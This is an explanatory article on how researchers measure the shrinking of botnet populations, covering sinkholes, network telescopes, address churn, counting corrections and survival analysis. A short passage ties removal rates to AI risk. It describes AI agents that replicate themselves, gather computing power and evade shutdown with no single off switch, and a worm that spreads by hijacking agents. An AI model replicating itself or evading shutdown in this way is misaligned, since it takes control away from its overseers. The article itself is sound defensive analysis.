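# How fast infected-computer populations shrink: botnet decay rates measured from sinkholes and scans, and their use for rogue AI agents

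## Botnets, sinkholes and what a half-life means

A botnet is a set of computers or other devices that carry the same malware and can be controlled remotely. Each infected machine is a bot. Operators use botnets to send spam, to flood websites with traffic until they go down, or to hide the source of other crimes. Researchers can detect bots from outside because bots have to contact other machines to get instructions, and many also search the internet for new devices to infect. By counting bots over months or years, researchers can estimate how fast infections disappear.

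Published estimates of how long infections last range from hours to years. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) puts the median lifetime of a bot in Mozi, a botnet made up largely of home routers and video recorders, at 7.32 hours. For Mirai, an older botnet of similar devices, *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found a median of 66 hours among broadband customers who had received no warning. QSnatch, which infects network storage boxes, has a 30% chance of remaining on a device after 180 days, according to *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*. Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, shrank by only 37% a year in the median country studied in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015).

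Part of this spread reflects real differences between botnets. QSnatch survives a reboot and Mirai does not, so one would expect QSnatch to last longer. But the Mozi and Conficker figures measure different quantities, and one botnet can have both a lifetime of hours and a rate of decline close to zero.

### Orders, and what happens when they stop

In the simplest arrangement, every bot calls a central command-and-control server. In *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones*, Dagon, Zou and Lee describe malware that contains a domain name, which the bot looks up. The bot then connects to a chat server or web page at that address to receive instructions or further programs to download. An operator who loses the server can point the same name at a new one. Mirai also had central servers, and its bots listened for attack commands while they scanned for new victims, according to *Understanding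 the Mirai Botnet* by Antonakakis, April and colleagues.

A central server is a weak point, and malware authors have found ways around it. Conficker computed a new list of 250 domain names every day. The attackers could reach their bots by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block or register all 250 each day. A later version raised the number to 50,000. Mozi has no command server. Its bots keep lists of other bots and pass the operator's instructions to each other. When one bot sends another a routine query, the reply is a file of instructions about one time in three.

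A takedown seizes or disables the servers or channels used to control a botnet. This stops the commands, but the malware stays on the infected machines. According to Asghari and colleagues, the attackers can regain control if they find a way to reconnect. The security hole that let the malware in also stays open, so a different attacker can use it. Six years after defenders cut Conficker off from its creators, nearly a million machines still had it.

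Some malware also spreads without orders. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen counted an average of 12,501 Mozi hosts a day roughly two years after someone had sent the botnet a command meant to shut it down. Nearly all of these hosts were still scanning, and the researchers saw no new instructions in ten months of observation. A count like this falls only when something happens to the machines themselves, such as an owner restarting a device whose malware lives only in memory, antivirus software deleting the infection, or someone throwing the old computer away.

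### Four instruments

A **sinkhole** is a server that defenders run at an address the bots contact for orders. It records the internet address of every bot that contacts it, and the time. Defenders usually set one up by taking over a domain name, according to *Sinkhole Event and HTTP Event Reports March 2022* (2022), from the nonprofit Shadowserver. Dagon and colleagues extracted the domain names from captured malware and persuaded the operators responsible for them to redirect the traffic. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reports that Shadowserver has sinkholed nearly 3 million devices in one recent botnet, BADBOX 2.0.

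A **network telescope**, also called a darknet, is a block of internet addresses that no machine uses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a telescope clearly shows malware that scans at random, but not malware that spreads in other ways. Antonakakis and colleagues used a telescope covering 4.7 million addresses. They could identify Mirai because each of its probes carried the target's address in a field that normally holds a random number.

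In an **internet-wide scan**, researchers probe every public address and record which devices answer and with what software, whereas a sinkhole records the infected machines that contact it. Shadowserver scans all of the older IPv4 address space 42 times a day. Scans can miss infections, though, because some malware, such as Mirai, switches off several of the services that a scanner would query.

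**Infection telemetry** consists of the reports that security software sends when it detects or removes malware on a device. It can record the removal, whereas the other three instruments show only that a bot is no longer detected. Its coverage is incomplete because routers and cameras rarely run such software, and Conficker disabled popular antivirus products on the computers it infected.

Researchers can also measure peer-to-peer botnets such as Mozi by joining the network and asking each bot for the addresses of others. Böck and colleagues got their Mozi figures this way. All these methods mostly yield internet addresses, so researchers have to correct the counts to estimate the number of machines.

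Most operators keep the addresses of their sinkholes secret, and a sinkhole looks much like a real command server from outside. Rahbarinia, Perdisci and colleagues warn in *SinkMiner* that the police or another security team may therefore shut one down by mistake, and the bots may then turn to a backup server that the defenders do not control.

### Lifetime, removal rate and net decline

Whatever the instrument, the arithmetic behind a changing count is the same:

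change in the count = new infections − removals

Dagon and colleagues write this as an equation, which they take from the standard mathematical model of epidemics. Let *I* be the number of infected machines and *S* the number of vulnerable machines that the malware has not reached yet. Leaving aside their main refinement, which allows for computers that people switch off at night, the rate of change is

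d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − μ*I*

The first term is new infections. β is the rate at which one infected machine infects any particular vulnerable one, so each infected machine causes β*S* new infections per unit of time. This replication rate, *b*, falls as the malware runs out of machines to infect. The second term is removals. People often confuse three quantities that come from this equation or are closely related to it.

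The **infection lifetime** is how long a machine stays infected. Researchers usually quote the median, the time by which half of infections are gone.

The **removal rate**, μ, is the chance per unit of time that an existing infection ends, whatever new ones appear elsewhere.

The **net rate of decline**, γ, is the fraction of the infected population lost per unit of time, after adding new infections. It equals the removal rate, μ, minus the new infection rate, *b*, so γ = μ − *b*.

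If γ stays constant, the count falls exponentially, and the time it takes to halve is

population half-life = 0.693 / γ

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A botnet that declines by 1% a day halves in 69 days. That says very little about how long any one machine stays infected, as three imaginary botnets of 10,000 machines show:

| Botnet | New infections per day | Removals per day | μ (per day) | γ (per day) | Median infection lifetime | Population half-life |
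|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: spreading has stopped | 0 | 100 | 1% | 1% | 69 days | 69 days |
| B: still spreading | 2,000 | 2,100 | 21% | 1% | 3.3 days | 69 days |
| C: spreading and removal balance | 2,100 | 2,100 | 21% | 0 | 3.3 days | never halves |

A and B have the same daily totals, and B and C have the same infection lifetimes, so neither measurement alone can tell all three apart. The median lifetime equals the half-life only in A, where there are no new infections. In general, since μ = γ + *b* and *b* cannot be negative, the removal rate is at least as high as the net rate of decline, and may be much higher.

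The Conficker figure is a value of γ. Asghari and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the falling part of each country's count and got a median of 0.009 per week, which is the 37% a year quoted above and a half-life of about 77 weeks. They mention that some companies had serious trouble with reinfection, so μ was presumably somewhat higher than γ.

Mozi looks more like botnet C. Over eight months, Böck and colleagues saw an average of 25,774 bot identifiers a day, of which 12,141 had first appeared that same day. Nearly half the botnet seemed to be new each day, yet the population fell by an average of only 1.3 a day.

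Böck and colleagues conclude that reboots account for most of the apparent births and deaths of Mozi bots. They timed each bot by its identifier, which changes whenever the device restarts. On most devices, Mozi also copies itself into the startup folders, so it runs again after a restart with a new identifier. The 7.32 hours is therefore probably closer to the time between restarts than to the time before anyone cleans the device, and a μ calculated from it would greatly overstate how fast infections end.

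Converting a lifetime to a single removal rate, μ, also assumes that every infection has the same constant chance of removal. If so, the median lifetime is 0.693/μ and the mean is 1/μ, or about 1.4 times the median. Mozi's mean lifetime was 41.13 hours, more than five times its median, so even by the identifier measure there was no single μ. Many bots vanished within hours, while a minority stayed for a very long time. The median describes the first group quite well but gives almost no information about the second.

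Dagon and colleagues use γ for the removal rate, written here as μ, while Asghari and colleagues use it for the net decline. Copying a γ from one paper into the other's equation therefore amounts to assuming that the malware has stopped spreading.

People who study AI risk want a number of this kind because the same subtraction applies to software agents that copy themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for an AI agent gaining the ability to duplicate itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, so that a population of copies keeps running without anyone's authorisation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that such a population would have no single off switch. Defenders would have to find and remove the copies wherever they ran, and whether the copies multiplied or died out would depend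 on whether *b* was larger than μ. Experiments can give some idea of *b*, but μ is harder to estimate. *AgentWorm* (2026), which models an attack that spreads between legitimate AI agents and hijacks them, assumes that 5% of infected agents recover in each cycle of interaction, as a stand-in for occasional human oversight. Botnet researchers have years of records from which to estimate a removal rate.

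## Counting infected machines

Those records start out as lists of internet addresses and times. To turn them into a count of machines, a researcher has to choose an instrument, decide what identifies a single bot, pick a period to count over, and correct for the remaining errors. These choices can greatly change the count. In November 2012, two methods of counting the same botnet on the same day gave 22,351 and 912,090 addresses.

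### What each instrument misses

A sinkhole records a bot only if the bot's connection reaches it. If a company firewall or an internet provider blocks the connection, the machine stays infected but never appears in the log. Some bots also leave a sinkhole that doesn't behave like the real command server. In early 2009, researchers took over Torpig, which stole bank logins from Windows computers, by registering domain names that its bots were about to look up. Their server had to send the short acknowledgement the bots expected, or the bots would have moved on to another domain, which the criminals already owned.

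A network telescope detects only malware that scans at random, and *Revisiting Mirai* (Ali, 2024) notes that some of the traffic it receives comes from misconfigured machines. Telescopes also take time to detect a bot. The IPv4 system has about 4.3 billion addresses, so a telescope with 65,000 of them, the size behind one widely used Mirai dataset, receives roughly one random probe in 66,000. A bot that sends 25 probes a second would hit it every 44 minutes on average. It would hit a telescope of 4.7 million addresses, like the one Antonakakis and colleagues used, about every 37 seconds. A small telescope therefore misses many bots that scan slowly or last less than an hour. It also underestimates how long the others last, because it records only the time between the first and last probes it receives from each.

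An internet-wide scan misses devices that it cannot reach from outside. It could have found at most about 20% of Torpig's machines, because the rest did not accept connections from the public internet. Scans work better for home routers, which usually have their own public addresses.

The interval between scans also affects the result. Moura, Gañán and colleagues (2015), in *How Dynamic is the ISPs Address Space?*, probed the roughly one million addresses of Shatel, an Iranian broadband provider, and compared the answers with the provider's logs. Over two weeks, about 94% of the addresses in the logs answered at least once, but the probes detected only about 65% of those addresses' total time online. In a separate one-week test, probing every five minutes produced more than twice as many sessions as the logs contained, and probing every 30 minutes produced only 61% as many. Frequent probing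 splits one session into two whenever a reply goes missing, while infrequent probing misses short sessions. The same errors affect estimates of infection lifetimes based on repeated scans.

The infection count in a security vendor's telemetry rises when the vendor gains customers and falls when malware disables its product, even if the actual number of infected machines hasn't changed. The share of reporting machines that are infected is a better measure, though it still describes only that vendor's customers.

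### Crawlers and sensors

Researchers who join a peer-to-peer botnet can count its bots with a crawler or a sensor. A crawler, as used in the Mozi study, requests the addresses of other bots from each bot. A sensor is a fake bot that gets onto other bots' peer lists and waits for them to contact it.

Most home and office machines sit behind a router or firewall that lets connections out but not in. A crawler can't contact these machines, and gets their addresses only if other bots pass them on. A sensor can record them because they connect to it.

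Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, in *SoK* (2013), tried both methods on seven botnets over the same 24 hours in November 2012. They had put the sensors in place three weeks earlier so that enough bots would know about them. The results for three of the botnets, counted in unique addresses, were:

| Botnet | Crawler, all addresses learned | Crawler, addresses that answered | Sensor | Sensor ÷ all learned | Sensor ÷ answered |
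|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 | 41 | 111 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 | 3.0 | 23 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 (largest network) | 350,436 | 88,804 | 443,039 | 1.3 | 5.0 |

The gap between the crawler's count and the sensor's depends on how each botnet shares addresses. A Sality bot gives out one address per request, and only addresses of bots that accept incoming connections, so a crawler finds almost none of the others. ZeroAccess bots share every kind of address, which brings the crawler's total close to the sensor's, but the crawler can't check most of them. The ZeroAccess sensor recorded 96% of the addresses that had answered the crawler but only 73% of all those the crawler had collected, presumably because many of the others were invalid. Zeus blocks any address that contacts its bots too often, so the researchers had to crawl slowly.

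Sensors are incomplete too. The Sality sensor missed about 9% of the addresses that had answered the crawler. Rossow and colleagues regard the combined results as reasonable lower bounds on the size of these botnets, but that is doubtful for a count of addresses, because one machine can use several in a day. Zeus bots carry identifiers, and the number seen by the sensor levelled off near 140,000, while the address count for the same day was 38% higher.

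### Addresses are not machines

Most malware doesn't give each bot a unique ID, so researchers count internet addresses instead. This can overcount infections because providers reassign addresses, so one machine may appear as several over time (address churn). It can also undercount them when several machines, such as those in one household, share a public address through network address translation (NAT).

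Researchers could measure both errors in the Torpig botnet because each bot sent an identifier computed from its hard disk. The identifiers weren't quite unique, so the researchers combined them with the operating system version, the language setting and the malware version. They then removed 114 visitors that looked like other researchers or curious outsiders. In ten days they counted 182,800 machines, which had connected from 1,247,642 IP addresses.

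| Country | Addresses | Machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.90 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.24 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.35 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.75 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.83 |

Germany had twice as many infections as the United States when counted by IP address, but fewer than half as many when counted by machine. One machine used 694 addresses in the ten days.

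Address sharing had the opposite effect, making the address count too low. About 79% of the machines were behind a NAT, proxy, firewall or similar device. One group of 9,336 of these bots shared only 2,753 public addresses, so an address count would have missed more than two thirds of the group. Churn caused a much larger error across Torpig as a whole, but that may not hold for other botnets or for later years, since providers have run short of IPv4 addresses and some now put many customers behind one.

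Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (2023), looked for shared IP addresses in Hajime, a peer-to-peer botnet of household devices. They searched for addresses where two bot identifiers alternated, which means that two infections were active at once. About 9.5% of Hajime's addresses showed this pattern, and two thirds of the networks where the botnet was present had at least one such address. For Mirai, that share of networks was 77%.

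The accuracy of a count based on identifiers depends on how long the identifiers last. Zeus computes its identifier from the computer's name and hard drive, so a machine that is cleaned and reinfected keeps the same one. Counting Zeus identifiers therefore gives a good estimate of the number of machines but can hide a removal followed by a reinfection. Mozi's identifiers change at every restart, so a restart can look like a removal followed by a new infection. Hajime's identifiers sometimes change more often than the machine's address does.

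Mirai has no built-in identifier for each infection, but a flaw in the way it generates random numbers leaves recognisable values in its probes. In *Quantifying autonomous system ip churn using attack traffic of botnets*, Griffioen used these values to detect when the same infection reappeared at a new address and to time how long it had kept the old one. Measurements made this way between April and August 2024 show that the Italian provider Wind Tre changes many of its customers' addresses after about 24 hours.

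Other providers reassign addresses very differently. In records from 2018, two thirds of Deutsche Telekom's address assignments lasted 24 hours, while Bell Canada's followed no regular schedule. Assignments also vary within a provider, and some parts of a network may hardly change addresses at all. No single correction factor will therefore work for a whole botnet, or even for a whole country.

### How long to count for

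Torpig had more than 60,000 machines active at any given moment, and 182,800 over the ten days. The larger figure includes machines that were switched off for part of the time and an estimated 49,294 that became infected during those ten days. Some of the others may have been cleaned before the period ended.

The address count was wrong in a different way, because it never levelled off. More than three quarters of the machines had called in within the first 48 hours, and new machines became rarer after that, but new addresses kept arriving at an average of 4,690 an hour. If the researchers had kept control for a month, they would have counted many more addresses without learning anything more about the size of the botnet.

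A short window reduces double counting, which is why Asghari and colleagues used hourly counts for Conficker. But it also misses machines that are switched off at the time, and in a worldwide botnet some machines are always off for the night. Böck and colleagues found 14 papers since 2004 that estimate the size of a botnet, with windows from 20 minutes to a month. The most common window was 24 hours, which is long enough for many providers to change a customer's address at least once.

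Another method is to count the addresses active at the same time and take the highest number reached. A machine normally has one public address at a time, so address churn has little effect. A better version finds the peak for each network separately and adds the peaks, so that the total includes the evening peaks in both Asia and Europe. The method needs almost continuous observation, because if a telescope detects each bot only occasionally, few bots will appear to be active at the same moment.

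### Correcting for churn

Böck and colleagues propose a method called CARDCount, which estimates the number of machines from a count of addresses over a long window. It uses separate data on how long each network lets a customer keep an address.

The first step is to sort the addresses by network, because networks differ so much. The second is to find the holding times, which come from RIPE Atlas, a project with more than 10,000 small measuring devices in volunteers' homes and offices. Each device has a permanent identifier and reports its public address every hour, so the researchers could see when the address changed.

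The third step is to work out how many addresses one machine would use. Suppose a network changes each address after a time *d*, and the researchers observe it for a time *T*. An address will show up in the data if the machine received it during the window, or less than *d* before the window opened. That is a total span of *d* + *T*, and the machine gets a new address every *d*, so

addresses per machine = (*d* + *T*) / *d*

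and therefore

machines = addresses × *d* / (*d* + *T*)

If a network changes each machine's address daily, a machine uses eight addresses on average during a seven-day window, because the window usually opens and closes partway through an assignment. If the researchers see 800 addresses in that network, they estimate 100 machines. In a network where customers keep an address for 30 days, they would estimate about 649 machines from 800 addresses.

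Holding times vary within a network, so CARDCount calculates *d* / (*d* + *T*) for each recorded holding time and averages the results. It then adds up the estimates for all the networks. The method also gives a 95% confidence interval.

The formula fits Torpig reasonably well. With daily address changes and a ten-day window, it predicts 11 addresses per machine. The German figure was 13.35, and the Torpig team saw rapid address changes most often on Deutsche Telekom's network.

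Böck and colleagues tested CARDCount on the RIPE Atlas devices themselves. They pretended not to know the identifiers, estimated the number of devices from the addresses alone, and compared the result with the true number. They then made the test harder by hiding each device at random for most of the day, to imitate a botnet that researchers can observe only some of the time. In this table, 1.00 would be a perfect estimate:

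| Method | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days | 1 day, each device visible in 30% of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique addresses | 1.14 | 2.06 | 5.12 | 1.10 |
| Peak active at once, by network | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| CARDCount | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

When devices are nearly always on and visible, the simple peak count is the best method. When they are visible less than a third of the time, the peak misses more than half of them, while CARDCount, which needs only one sighting of each address, loses very little.

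The test is favourable, however, because the holding times came from the same devices that the researchers were counting. They found that errors of two hours in the holding times made little difference to the estimate, but errors of 12 or 24 hours moved it outside its original confidence interval. In the few networks where they could compare the Atlas holding times with those of real bots, the averages differed by 8.6 hours for Hajime and 16 hours for Mirai.

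The true size of a real botnet is usually unknown, so estimates can't be checked against it. Böck and colleagues describe CARDCount as 51.6% more accurate than the peak method for Hajime, and 69.1% more accurate for Mirai, over 28 days. Those percentages are the gap between the two estimates, assuming CARDCount's is right. That assumption may well be fair given the Atlas results, but the percentages don't independently test CARDCount's accuracy.

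CARDCount does not correct for shared addresses. It also needs holding times, which in 2018 were available for only 39 networks, containing 1.5% of Hajime's addresses and 3.9% of Mirai's. Coverage has improved since, but the researchers still recommend the peak method for networks without holding times.

CARDCount assumes that each machine stays infected and online for the whole window, which is its most troublesome error for studying removal. If eight machines in a network with daily address changes each have the malware for a few hours during one week, they use eight addresses, and CARDCount reports one machine. In a network where addresses last for months, it would report nearly all eight. A long-window estimate therefore falls somewhere between the average number infected and the total ever infected, depending on how often the provider changes addresses. For Mirai, in the networks with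 good data, CARDCount gave an average of 2,980 machines for a single day and 8,654 for 28 days. A series of one-day estimates is safer for following a decline, and Böck and colleagues also suggest shorter windows when bots come and go quickly.

### Drops that are not cleanup

Many of these errors would not bias an estimate of decline if they stayed constant. A sinkhole that records only one bot in ten will still show a halving when the botnet halves. But if the error changes during the study, the change will show up in the fitted curve as infections appearing or disappearing.

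**The sinkhole stops working.** The researchers studying Torpig temporarily lost one of their domains after an abuse complaint, but the bots moved to a backup domain that the researchers also owned, so the count continued. On February 4 the criminals sent out a new version of the malware that looked up different domains, and the researchers lost control even though nobody had cleaned the machines. This kind of failure appears in the data as a sudden fall in every country at once, often within hours, while cleanup is usually slower and more uneven. If the sinkhole comes back, the count returns to about its old level, which would not happen after a cleanup unless all the machines were reinfected.

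**The sinkhole's domain lapses.** Someone has to keep renewing the domains, sometimes for many years. In *Cracking the Wall of Confinement* (2019), Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues traced more than 600,000 seized domains and found that renewal often fails. The group that fought Conficker had pointed about 212,000 domains to three name servers, the machines that supply a domain's address. Those servers' own domains expired in February 2011, and other people bought them, gaining control of the traffic from tens of thousands of Conficker domains. In July 2018, 29,677 domains still pointed to those servers.

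When a sinkhole's original operator loses some of its domains, its count drops on the day they change hands. The percentage drop may be smaller than the share of domains lost, because a Conficker bot tries many domains and might reach the sinkhole through another. Alowaisheq and colleagues counted domains, not bots, so their study doesn't show how much this affected any published Conficker count. Researchers can compare the dates in old registration records with any sudden drops in the series.

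Of the domains seized in the study's last ten months, 14% were back on the market by the time it ended. Companies that sell domain names kept seized domains for about a year on average, and Microsoft kept them for about three. A long series of infection counts from a changing set of domains can therefore decline simply because the set has shrunk.

If a provider blocks the kind of traffic that Mirai uses to scan, its infected customers disappear from a network telescope's data the same day, while counts for other networks are unaffected. The customers' devices may still be infected. But the filter can also stop attackers from reaching vulnerable devices, which lowers the rate of new infections and causes a real decline. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) used more than four years of telescope data to study how providers' countermeasures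 affected Mirai. With a telescope alone, it is hard to tell cleaned devices from infected ones whose probes are blocked. The immediate drop is more likely to be lost visibility, while a slower fall afterwards is more likely to be real. A sinkhole or a scan of the same network can help distinguish the two, provided the filter doesn't block that as well.

When a provider moves its customers behind shared addresses, the number of infected addresses falls but the total number of calls or probes stays about the same, so each address appears busier. If the malware uses identifiers, several identifiers will start to appear at one address. Some shared systems instead increase the number of infected addresses, because they give a customer a different public address for each connection. Böck and colleagues found Mirai infections that used at least three addresses for less than ten minutes each, and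 removed the surrounding blocks of addresses from their data.

A change in holding times can be just as misleading. By the formula above, if a provider switches from changing addresses daily to changing them monthly, the number of addresses per machine in a weekly count falls from 8 to about 1.2. The count for that provider would fall by 85% even if no machines were cleaned.

### Checking a published botnet size

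- Is it a count of addresses, identifiers or estimated machines? If it uses identifiers, find out whether they survive a restart or a reinfection.
- How long was the window? A daily total and a monthly total for the same botnet are different quantities.
- Could the instrument detect machines behind a home router? For a peer-to-peer botnet, check whether the number comes from a crawler or a sensor.
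- Which providers contribute most of the addresses? A few with daily address changes can dominate the total.
- Does the confidence interval cover missing machines and shared addresses, or only sampling error? CARDCount's covers only the latter.
- If the count falls suddenly, did it fall everywhere or at one provider, and does a second instrument show the same thing?

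## Estimating a rate of decline from the counts

Researchers can turn a series of counts into a rate in two ways. They can fit a curve to the total, which gives the net rate of decline, γ, and requires only one number per day. Or they can follow individual infections until each one ends, which gives infection lifetimes and the removal rate, μ. This second method, known as survival analysis, requires some way of recognising the same machine from one day to the next.

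### Fitting a curve to the total

If a botnet loses the same fraction of its machines every day, the count follows

*I*(*t*) = *I*₀ e^(−γ*t*)

where *I*₀ is the count at the start. The logarithm of this curve is a straight line with slope −γ, so researchers can plot the logarithm of the count against time and draw the line that comes closest to the points. With only two counts, the calculation is

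γ = ln(first count / last count) / days between them

Suppose a sinkhole's daily count falls from 200,000 bots to 150,000 over 90 days. The natural logarithm of 200,000/150,000 is 0.288, and dividing it by 90 days gives a γ of 0.0032 a day, or a half-life of about 217 days.

Now suppose the sinkhole lost 10% of its view during those 90 days, perhaps because some of its domains lapsed. With its original view, it would have logged 166,667 bots at the end, which gives a γ of 0.0020 a day and a half-life of about 342 days. The 10% loss made the botnet appear to shrink 58% faster than it did.

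If the view shrinks gradually, the error can't be detected from the fit. The line may pass close to every point and have a narrow confidence interval, because the interval reflects only the scatter around the line. A longer study reduces the error. If the same 10% loss happened over three years, the measured half-life would be 327 days, close to the true 342.

Sudden changes are easier to spot. Böck and colleagues recorded a drop in Hajime between 24 December 2022 and 26 January 2023 because a fault had slowed two of their crawlers over the holidays. Their Mozi count rose on 19 July 2022 because they had added a third crawler in a different location. A curve fitted across either change would partly reflect the change in the crawlers, not just changes in the botnet.

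The fit also has to start after the botnet has peaked, as it did when Asghari and colleagues studied Conficker.

### Why the total gives only the net rate

γ is μ minus the replication rate, *b*, so many pairs of values produce the same curve. Huynh, Scott and Thomas (2022) point out in *Inferring Density-Dependent Population Dynamics Mechanisms through Rate Disambiguation for Logistic Birth-Death Processes* that adding the same amount to both rates leaves the difference unchanged. The fall from 200,000 to 150,000 fits a botnet with no new infections, a μ of 0.0032 a day and a median lifetime of 217 days. It fits equally well if *b* is 0.01 and μ is 0.0132, for a median lifetime of 53 days, or if *b* is 0.2 and μ is 0.2032, for a median lifetime of 3.4 days. Counting more often doesn't help distinguish these botnets, because all three have the same expected count every day.

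Researchers need other data to separate the rates. If they follow individual infections, they can estimate μ and subtract γ to get *b*. If they can recognise new infections, they can divide the number of new infections each day by the number already present to get *b*, then add γ to get μ. If they know the malware has stopped spreading, they can set *b* to zero, so γ equals μ.

Restarts inflate the count of new infections in Hajime, as they do in Mozi. Restarting a device removes Hajime, but the device then gets reinfected and receives a new identifier. About 44% of the Hajime identifiers that Böck and colleagues saw on an average day were new, but most of the new ones probably belonged to devices that had been in the botnet before.

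The rates can also be separated, at least in principle, by looking at how much the count fluctuates. Huynh and colleagues treat each birth and death as a chance event. Over a short time Δ*t*, the count then changes as follows:

average change = (*b* − μ) × *I* × Δ*t*

variance of the change = (*b* + μ) × *I* × Δ*t*

The average daily loss gives the difference between the two rates and its variance gives their sum, so together they determine both rates. The botnet of 200,000 machines loses an average of 640 a day in all three cases. With no new infections, the daily loss has a standard deviation of about 25 machines. If *b* is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 284.

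Huynh and colleagues tested this method on simulated cell populations, to tell whether a drug kills cells or only stops them dividing. *Inferring birth versus death dynamics for ecological interactions in stochastic heterogeneous populations* (Beckman, Cho and Huynh, 2024) extended it to populations containing several interacting types. The method is unlikely to work on a sinkhole's log, because a 1% change in coverage would move the count by 2,000, far more than the fluctuations it relies on. The equations also assume that removals happen independently, but they come in batches when a provider cleans up its network.

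Biologists have a related problem when they estimate birth and death rates from a family tree. According to *Information on hidden birth events restores identifiability in phylodynamic inference* (2026), they can't determine rates that change over time from the tree alone, but they can if they also know the number of hidden births. In a botnet, the hidden births would be infections that begin and end between two counts.

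### Following individual infections

Survival analysis comes largely from medicine, where researchers use it to study how long patients live after a diagnosis or stay well after treatment. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the method for cancer researchers, and botnet researchers use the same definitions with infections in place of patients.

The **survival curve**, *S*(*t*), is the probability that an infection lasts longer than time *t*. It starts at 100% and reaches 50% at the median lifetime.

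The **hazard**, *h*(*t*), is the chance per unit of time that an infection ends at age *t*, given that it has lasted that long. If the hazard is the same at every age, it equals μ, and the survival curve is exponential.

Some infections are still present when the study ends, so researchers know only that they lasted at least that long. This is called **censoring**, specifically right-censoring. It also happens when researchers lose track of a machine partway through, for instance because the customer changes provider. An infection that began at an unknown time before the first sighting is left-censored.

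The usual way to draw a survival curve from censored data is the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time an infection ends, the researcher multiplies the current survival probability by the share of machines under observation that stayed infected. Here is an invented study of ten machines over 30 days:

| Day | Event | Infected machines under observation just before | Survival probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
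| 2 | 2 removals | 10 | 8/10 = 80% |
| 5 | 1 removal | 8 | 80% × 7/8 = 70% |
| 8 | 1 customer leaves | 7 | 70% |
| 12 | 2 removals | 6 | 70% × 4/6 = 47% |
| 30 | Study ends | 4 | 47% |

The median lifetime of the ten machines is 12 days. Leaving out the five whose infections never ended would lower it to 5 days.

We can estimate μ from the same data by dividing the five removals by the 161 days that the ten machines spent, in total, infected and under observation. This gives 3.1% a day. If that rate were constant, the median lifetime would be 22 days rather than 12. The medians differ because all the removals came early. With so few machines, this could be luck. At 3.1% a day, the last four would all survive from day 12 to day 30 about one time in nine.

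The method assumes that machines lost from observation were as likely to stay infected as those that remained. Botnet data can easily break this assumption, because outside instruments can't detect a bot once a provider quarantines the customer, and quarantined customers are more likely than others to be cleaning their devices. Verstegen (2019), in *Understanding the role of IoT end users in Mirai-like bot remediation*, dealt with this at the Dutch provider KPN by recording the end of quarantine as the last detection, unless the bot reappeared afterwards. That probably makes some lifetimes slightly too long, since a customer may clean a device before asking for the connection back.

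Researchers often compare two survival curves with the **log-rank test**. At each removal, the test calculates how many removals each group would be expected to have if the hazards were equal, then compares the totals with the actual numbers. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* applied it to 760 customers of a Dutch provider, and provider trials of customer warnings use it the same way. The test statistic was 96 for QSnatch against Mirai and 80 for QSnatch against a group of Windows infections, where anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A large statistic shows that the curves differ, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference, because it also grows with the number of infections. The test can also miss a real difference if the curves cross.

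### When some infections last days and others last years

Imagine 100,000 infected machines and no new infections. Half the machines belong to a group with a half-life of 5 days, perhaps because their owners often switch them off. The other half belong to a group with a half-life of two years. This is what researchers would find if they calculated a single half-life from the first and last counts:

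| Length of study | Count at the end | Half-life found | Machines forecast after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 49,377 | 29 days | fewer than 1 |
| 90 days | 45,905 | 80 days | fewer than 1 |
| 1 year | 35,355 | 243 days | 552 |
| 3 years | 17,678 | 438 days | 5,568 |

The true number after five years is 8,839. The count falls by half in the first month and then almost stalls, so a short study greatly overstates long-run removal. If the researchers with 90 days of data left out the first 30, they would get a half-life of 570 days, much closer to that of the remaining machines.

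In this example, the average hazard falls from about 7% a day at the start to 0.3% after 30 days and 0.1% after 90, because the machines that are easy to clean drop out first. No individual machine has become harder to clean, so a falling hazard alone doesn't show that infections become harder to remove as they age.

A common curve for this situation is the Weibull, which has one more parameter than the exponential. With a median lifetime of *m*, it can be written as

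*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*m*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the exponential. If *k* is less than 1, the hazard falls with age. The figures for QSnatch in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* show how much this matters. The median was 76 days, and the table below uses it for both curves, with *k* set to 0.5 as an illustration:

| Share still infected after | 7 days | 180 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 94% | 19% | 4% |
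| Weibull, *k* = 0.5 | 81% | 34% | 22% |
| Observed | almost 80% | about 30% | 10% or less |

The Weibull is much closer than the exponential at 7 and 180 days but too high at one year, so a good fit over six months does not guarantee a good fit at twelve. The exponential is probably too low at one year. The one-year figure is rough because the study reported the end of the curve separately for two groups. About 10% of the customers the researchers had not interviewed were still infected, while none of the interviewed customers were.

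As with Mozi, the gap between mean and median rules out a constant μ for the Windows infections, which lasted a mean of 36 days and a median of zero. QSnatch's median is close to the 75 days that a constant μ predicts from its mean of 108 days, but the match is a coincidence. A quarter of QSnatch infections ended within 3 days, which would have taken 31 days at a constant μ with that mean.

Verstegen fitted exponential, Weibull, log-normal and log-logistic curves to the same data and chose between them using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. This is a reasonable way to describe the data, but it can't show which curve will hold after the study ends.

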